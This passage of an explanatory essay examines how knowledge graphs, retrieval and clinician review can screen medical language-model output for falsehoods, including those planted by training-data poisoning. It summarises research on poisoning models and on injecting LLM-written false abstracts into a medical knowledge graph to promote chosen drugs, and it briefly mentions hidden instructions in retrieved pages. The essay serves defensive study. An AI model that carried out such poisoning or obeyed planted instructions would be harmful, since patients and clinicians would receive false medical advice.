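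Even tracing a model's false claim to particular pages wouldn't show that someone poisoned the training data, since honest authors also publish false claims. Investigators would need evidence about where the pages came from, such as hundreds of near-identical articles appearing on new websites within a few days.

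## How well can a knowledge graph screen out the harm?

We often can't find out where a model learned a false claim, but a program can check the claim before anyone acts on it. Alber and colleagues proposed doing this with a knowledge graph, a database of concepts joined by named relations. Each entry is a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". The program compares the model's output with these entries, so it works the same way whether a false claim came from a poisoned corpus, an honest mistake on the web or a guess.

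### From a sentence to a flag

The screen first finds the medical terms in the output. It then turns each claim linking two of those terms into a triplet and looks for a match in the graph. If there is no match, it flags the claim.

Suppose a model writes, "Glucophage is a common first treatment for adult-onset diabetes." Glucophage is a brand name for metformin, and adult-onset diabetes is an old name for type 2 diabetes, so a program that compared only spellings would find no match in the graph. The screen first has to convert both to standard names. The claim then becomes "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes", which is in the graph, so it passes.

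If the model writes, "Metformin clears up bacterial pneumonia," the triplet is "metformin, treats, bacterial pneumonia". The graph contains the drug and the disease but no "treats" relation between them, so the screen flags the claim.

Medical databases mostly record what drugs do, because the list of things they don't do is endless. The screen therefore flags any claim missing from the graph. It can catch the false claim that metformin cures pneumonia, for example, even if nobody has ever rebutted it and the graph has no entry contradicting it. But it also flags any true claim that the graph lacks.

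According to NYU Langone, the team favors the method because it works with any model, is interpretable, and runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware. Working with any model matters most for a hospital that uses a commercial one, since the hospital can read the model's output but can't inspect its weights or training text. Because the method is interpretable, a clinician can see which triplet had no match and decide whether the model or the graph is wrong.

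There is also some evidence that fixed medical databases contain information that language models miss. Artsi and colleagues describe a test in which established drug-interaction software identified 280 clinically relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists, while GPT-4 identified 80. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) used a similar check, though not to detect poisoning. In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, they had ChatGPT link diseases to drugs, symptoms and genes, then looked the links up in biomedical ontologies, which are formal catalogues of medical concepts.

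### Sensitivity, precision and F1

The 2025 screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content in the team's test, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The 91.9% is its sensitivity, R, the share of harmful passages that it flagged. Precision, P, is the share of flagged passages that were in fact harmful. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The abstract doesn't give the precision, but rearranging the formula does:

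P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803

So about 80.3% of flags were right. Artsi and colleagues give 81.3%, which would make the F1 score 86.3%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it could only put the figure between 80.2% and 80.4%. A mistyped digit could explain it, and so could averaging over several runs, since the average of the F1 scores need not equal the F1 score calculated from average precision and recall. The difference is too small to affect anything below.

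Precision also depends on what share of the test passages were harmful, which neither the abstract nor the reports on the study give. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful passages and 1,000 safe ones. The screen would flag 919 of the harmful ones. If those were 80.3% of all flags, the screen would have flagged about 1,145 passages in total, including about 226 safe ones, or 23% of the safe passages.

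An F1 score is hard to judge without knowing what share of the passages were harmful. A program that flagged every passage would score 67% if half were harmful, and 85.7% if three-quarters were.

### False alarms in ordinary use

Harmful passages should be much rarer in actual use than in a test where they make up half the sample. TechSpot reported that over 7% of a poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. If 7% of 1,000 passages were harmful, the screen would catch about 64 of the 70. It would also flag 23% of the 930 safe ones, or about 210, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be correct.

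This result depends heavily on the assumed test.

| Harmful share of the test passages | Safe passages wrongly flagged | False flags per 1,000 passages in use | Flags in use that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 23 | 73% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 70 | 48% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 210 | 23% |

Each row fits the published sensitivity and F1 score equally well, and the last two columns assume that 7% of passages in use are harmful. An even split of harmful and safe passages is a common test design, but it is only a guess here. The table is needed because the published summary omits the rate of false alarms on safe text.

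A better model produces fewer harmful passages, so a smaller share of the same screen's flags would be correct. If only 2% of passages were harmful, the screen from the half-and-half test would give about 18 correct flags and 221 false ones per 1,000 passages, so about one flag in thirteen would be right.

A hospital that blocked every flagged passage would lose nearly a quarter of its good answers. It might accept that loss if it only wanted to reduce the risk in what patients read, because screening would cut the share of harmful passages from 7% to 0.8%, or about 6 of the remaining 726.

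### True claims missing from the graph

Gaps in the graph could easily produce this many false alarms. Suppose a safe passage contains five true claims, the graph includes 95% of such claims, and one unmatched claim is enough to flag the passage. If the gaps fall at random, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 99% of claims in the graph, it would be 5%. Long answers are therefore more likely to be flagged, even when every sentence is correct.

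*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) took claims from three medical models' answers and checked whether two existing knowledge graphs contained both concepts in each claim. A graph built to find new uses for existing drugs covered 62.7% of the pairs, while BioPortal, a collection of many medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The drug graph did better on consumer questions, which are often about medicines (78%), than on PubMedQA's research questions (45%). These figures overstate how many claims the graphs can check, since a graph can contain both concepts without containing the relation between them.

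Their checker also retrieves research abstracts, has a small language model judge whether they support each claim, and then adjusts the verdict with the graph. With the abstracts alone, it labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted. Adding the drug graph raised that to 34.2%, while adding BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the nine-point gap between the graphs to coverage, because the checker can wrongly reject a claim that the graph lacks.

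The drug graph did halve the rate of contradictions for one of the three models, from 20.7% to 10.4%. The team also applied an extra rule to BioPortal but not to the drug graph. Averaged over the three models, the rate was 19.9% with text alone, 20.4% with BioPortal and 15.0% with BioPortal plus the rule, so the rule seems to have made more difference than the coverage did. These averages are well below the headline rates, so the two sets of figures must come from different selections of claims or settings.

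The rule lets the graph intervene only when the text strongly supports a claim and the graph strongly opposes it. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in these children, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The retrieved text didn't mention the syndrome, so the text check gave the claim a probability of 0.93. The graph gave it 0.05. The checker combines the two as

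logit(combined) = β × logit(text) + (1 − β) × logit(graph)

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and β is the weight of the text. The combined probability was 0.18, which means that the graph had about three-quarters of the weight, and the checker rejected the claim. The rule came into play for about 12% of the claims that the program could link to the graph.

For the rest of the claims, the checker is supposed to keep the verdict from the text. This reduces false alarms on claims the graph barely covers, but it also means that the checker, unlike the 2025 screen, can't flag a claim just because no entry supports it.

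It is less clear how much the graph improved accuracy. According to the paper, when the combined and text-only verdicts differed, human judges agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. The two figures can't both be right as described. A judge can agree with only one of two opposite verdicts, so the rates can't add up to more than 100%. They may come from a wider set of claims.

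When the graph changed a verdict, the change was correct for 72% of claims about drugs' side effects and 68% of claims about treatments. For general lifestyle advice, 23% of the changes made the verdict worse. A screen might reasonably be strict about drugs and lenient about exercise and sleep.

### Scoring a claim instead of rejecting it

A graph can also provide indirect evidence for a claim that has no entry of its own. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a checker called FAITH on the Unified Medical Language System, a US reference collection with 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relations. GPT-4o extracts the claims. If the graph lacks one of the concepts in a claim, FAITH marks the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. Otherwise it finds the shortest chain of relations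 between the two concepts and scores the claim roughly as follows:

score = similarity of the relations ÷ total cost of the links

The similarity is high when the relations in the chain have nearly the same meaning as the relation in the claim. Longer chains score lower, and so do chains that pass through very general concepts such as "disease". For example, a graph might link metformin to type 2 diabetes by "treats", and type 2 diabetes to kidney disease by "can cause". That chain connects metformin to kidney disease, but it's poor evidence that metformin treats kidney disease. The extra link and the mismatched relation should both lower the score.

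The type of relation matters even when the chain has only one link. A drug may be directly linked to a disease because it treats the disease or because patients with the disease must not take it. Zhou and colleagues include the similarity measure partly to separate these cases. A checker that tested only whether the two concepts were connected would approve some of the most dangerous advice.

The team had 20 UK clinicians rate answers to 16 medical questions, some written by two language models and some from official sources. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation for a standard measure of word overlap was 0.081. There were at most 48 answers, three per question, so FAITH's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

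FAITH was less good at finding which claim was wrong. Clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each faulty answer, and FAITH identified it with a precision of 0.65, a sensitivity of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.62. In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones. That would help a reviewer with a long answer, but not much if the answer makes only six claims.

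| | Alber and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the graph lacks the claim | Flags it | Leaves it out if a concept is unknown, otherwise scores an indirect chain | Relies on retrieved text |
| What the test measured | Harmful content caught | Agreement with clinicians, and finding the worst claim | Agreement with human judges |
| Result | Sensitivity 91.9%, F1 85.7% | Correlation 0.696, F1 0.62 | 69.8%, against 63.4% with text alone |
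| Output of poisoned models | Yes | No | No |

The 2025 screen had an easier task than FAITH, so its higher F1 score (85.7% against 0.62) doesn't show that it is better. It had to decide whether a passage was harmful, while FAITH had to pick the same worst claim as a clinician, and clinicians may disagree about which of two errors is worse. Of the three, only the 2025 screen has a result on deliberately corrupted models, but the two later papers are more informative about ordinary errors, the kind most users will meet.

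The difference in the table's first row would matter if a model claimed that blue light causes bixonimania, a made-up eye condition. The 2025 screen should flag the claim, provided it recognises the unfamiliar word as a medical term. FAITH would label the claim unverifiable, and the rest of the answer could still score well.

### What a triplet leaves out

A triplet holds two concepts and a relation, and a lot of dangerous advice doesn't fit into that form.

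Negation is the simplest problem. If a program extracts "metformin", "treat" and "type 2 diabetes" but misses the word "not", it will approve the false claim that metformin does not treat type 2 diabetes. It will also flag the correct statement that metformin doesn't treat pneumonia. Good software can handle plain negatives, but medical falsehoods are often subtler. In the 2025 team's fake study on opening a skull without anaesthesia, the only false part is "without", and a graph may well link the operation to anaesthesia, so the claim could pass the screen.

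Wrong doses are even harder to catch. "Take ten grams of metformin a day for type 2 diabetes" is advice to take several times the maximum dose, but it produces the same triplet as sound advice. To catch the error, the graph would need safe dose ranges for each drug, and the screen would have to extract numbers and units. Safe ranges also vary with age, weight and kidney function.

A screen that checks only the model's output can miss dangers specific to the patient. Metformin is a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes but unsuitable for people with severe kidney disease. The graph may record this, but the screen won't check for it unless the output mentions the kidneys. A screen could also miss the harmful drug pair in Yifan Yang's fine-tuning experiment, ibuprofen and warfarin. Each drug has legitimate uses, so the screen could approve the two recommendations separately and miss the danger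 of combining them.

A knowledge graph can't check what a reply leaves out. If someone describes crushing chest pain and the model replies only that antacids relieve heartburn, the reply is true but could be fatal. The needless scans in Yang's experiment are less harmful but also hard to catch, because "this patient should have an MRI" doesn't contradict any general fact about MRI.

The 91.9% sensitivity therefore applies to the mixture of falsehoods in the team's test. Many of those were probably about treatments and side effects, which are easy to express as triplets. Sensitivity could be much lower for wrong doses or missing warnings. A useful follow-up would report it separately for each kind of error, since a screen that caught nearly every false treatment but no wrong doses could still have a high average.

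Errors can also enter before the lookup. Zhou and colleagues warn that a mistake in extracting claims carries through to the final score. Their system extracts claims with GPT-4o, and Ji and colleagues use smaller language models trained to imitate GPT-4.1. The graph's reference facts are independent of the model under test, but a poisoned or error-prone language model could still extract the claims incorrectly before the program looks them up.

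### Outdated and poisoned graphs

The screen depends on the graph's entries being correct, and medical entries go out of date. TechSpot notes that even PubMed contains treatments and tests that better ones have since replaced. If a graph keeps an old entry, the screen approves outdated advice. If nobody has yet added a new treatment, the screen flags correct advice about it. This second error would be a particular problem for questions like those Vladika and colleagues collected, in which newer evidence had changed the verdict, because a good model trained on recent text could give the new answer and fail the check.

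Zhou and colleagues tested how well FAITH works with a damaged graph. Removing 20% of the concepts made its results worse, and so did adding random false links equal to 20% of the total. Removing 20% of the links seems to have mattered less, presumably because FAITH can often find another chain between the same concepts. The 2025 screen needs a matching entry for each claim, so missing links should affect it more than they affect FAITH.

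Random errors are a milder test than deliberate ones. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested deliberate errors in a medical knowledge graph that software had built from 3,818,528 papers. Researchers use such graphs to rank drugs by their likely relevance to a disease. The team had a language model write a false abstract promoting a chosen drug and added it to the real ones. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, one false abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

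The ranking is so sensitive because many pairs have little or no text linking them. Adding one false link directly to the graph raised the share of promoted drugs ranked first from 0.3% to 48.2%. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than well-known ones, much as an invented disease is easier to plant in a corpus than a new falsehood about vaccines.

A graph built from peer-reviewed papers was harder to poison than one of the same size built from preprints. Larger graphs with more types of concept were also harder to poison. Strict filtering of suspicious links reduced the effect of the false abstracts, but it also removed many genuine links. When the team used GPT-4 as a filter instead, 78.2% of the false abstracts got past even its strict setting.

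The 71.3% doesn't carry over to the 2025 screen, because Yang and colleagues' attack changed a ranking, which depends on the whole pattern of links, while the screen looks up individual claims. A lookup is safer in one respect, because a false entry about one drug shouldn't affect claims about others. But a single false entry could be enough to make the screen pass the planted claim instead of flagging it.

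The worst case is a paper whose false claim enters both the training corpus and the knowledge graph. The model would learn the claim, and the screen would then approve it because it matches an entry in the graph. Using the same medical papers to train the model and build the graph makes this more likely.

TechSpot describes the 2025 team's graph as "validated", which suggests more control over its entries than the automatically built graph had. Entries that experts have checked should be much harder to poison, but they take longer to add, so the graph will lack more new findings and cause more false alarms. A graph that software updates from the latest preprints is more current but easier to poison. For a screen meant to catch planted falsehoods, the slower, expert-checked graph seems the better choice, at least for drugs and doses.

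### Retrieval from trusted sources

A retrieval system searches a chosen collection, such as clinical guidelines, and puts relevant passages in the prompt before the model answers. Full passages can contain the doses, exceptions and patient groups that triplets leave out. A hospital can also update the collection without changing the model.

Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that in the 2025 study, neither retrieval nor adjustments after training helped with the corrupted models' false claims. The trade article *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, which covers the same study, describes their effect as limited. Neither gives figures, so readers can't tell whether retrieval did nothing or reduced the harm by an amount too small to detect.

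This failure is a little surprising, because other models follow supplied text closely. Mo and colleagues found that models accepted trial reports about heroin, and Tian and Rizoiu's models stopped claiming arson arrests when the prompt included the correct legal categories. The medical team's small research models may have been poor at using long prompts, or the search may have returned text that was on the right topic but didn't contradict the planted claim. A current commercial model with good guidelines in its prompt might do much better, but researchers would need to test a poisoned version to find out.

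Retrieval can also fail. The aspirin claim passed Ji and colleagues' text check because the retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome. *HealthContradict* (2026) points out that a search can return sources that disagree about the same health claim. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) warns that a retrieved web page or clinical note can carry hidden instructions that change what the model does, and says this is often a more pressing risk for retrieval systems than poisoned training data. Searching only a collection the hospital controls would avoid much of this, though patients' notes would still come from outside that collection.

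Having the model check itself takes fewer resources than using either a graph or a trusted collection. Artsi and colleagues describe chain-of-verification, in which a model drafts an answer and then rechecks each fact in it. In one test on lists of names, this raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36. Another method samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Both should help catch guesses, since the details of a guess tend to change from one answer to the next. Planted claims are harder to catch because a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample and confirm it when rechecking, so the check needs a source of facts outside the model.

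### Human review

Clinicians can judge what a graph can't, including whether a dose suits the patient and whether the answer leaves out an urgent warning. Their time is the main limit. In the example with 1,000 passages and a 7% rate of harm, a team without a screen would have to read all 1,000. With the screen from the half-and-half test, it could read only the 274 flagged passages, almost three-quarters fewer, and see 64 of the 70 harmful ones.

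A screen can also make human review less reliable. After dismissing three false alarms for every real one, a tired reviewer may start dismissing real ones too. Clinicians may also trust a passage more because it passed, even though the screen never checked its dose. Artsi and colleagues call this over-reliance automation bias. Giving a person an accurate program also doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions. In a randomised trial they describe, 50 physicians made no more accurate diagnoses with GPT-4's help than without it, although GPT-4 alone was about 90% accurate.

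A hospital could guard against misses by having clinicians read a random sample of the passages that the screen approved. If 6 in 726 were harmful, they would have to read about 120 to expect to find one, so they would need a fairly large sample or a long period of sampling. They would find misses more efficiently by sampling answers about doses, children and drug combinations, where a graph is weakest.

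Zhou and colleagues combined the graph with retrieval. For the MedQA questions on which GPT-4o's answers had the lowest FAITH scores, they either gave the model retrieved facts or had it decline to answer. Both methods improved accuracy, and choosing answers by FAITH score worked better than choosing those the model was least certain about. Retrieving facts only for low-scoring answers also cost less than retrieving them for every question. A hospital could use the same arrangement, sending a low-scoring answer back for a second attempt with guidelines in the prompt, and then to a clinician if it scored low again.
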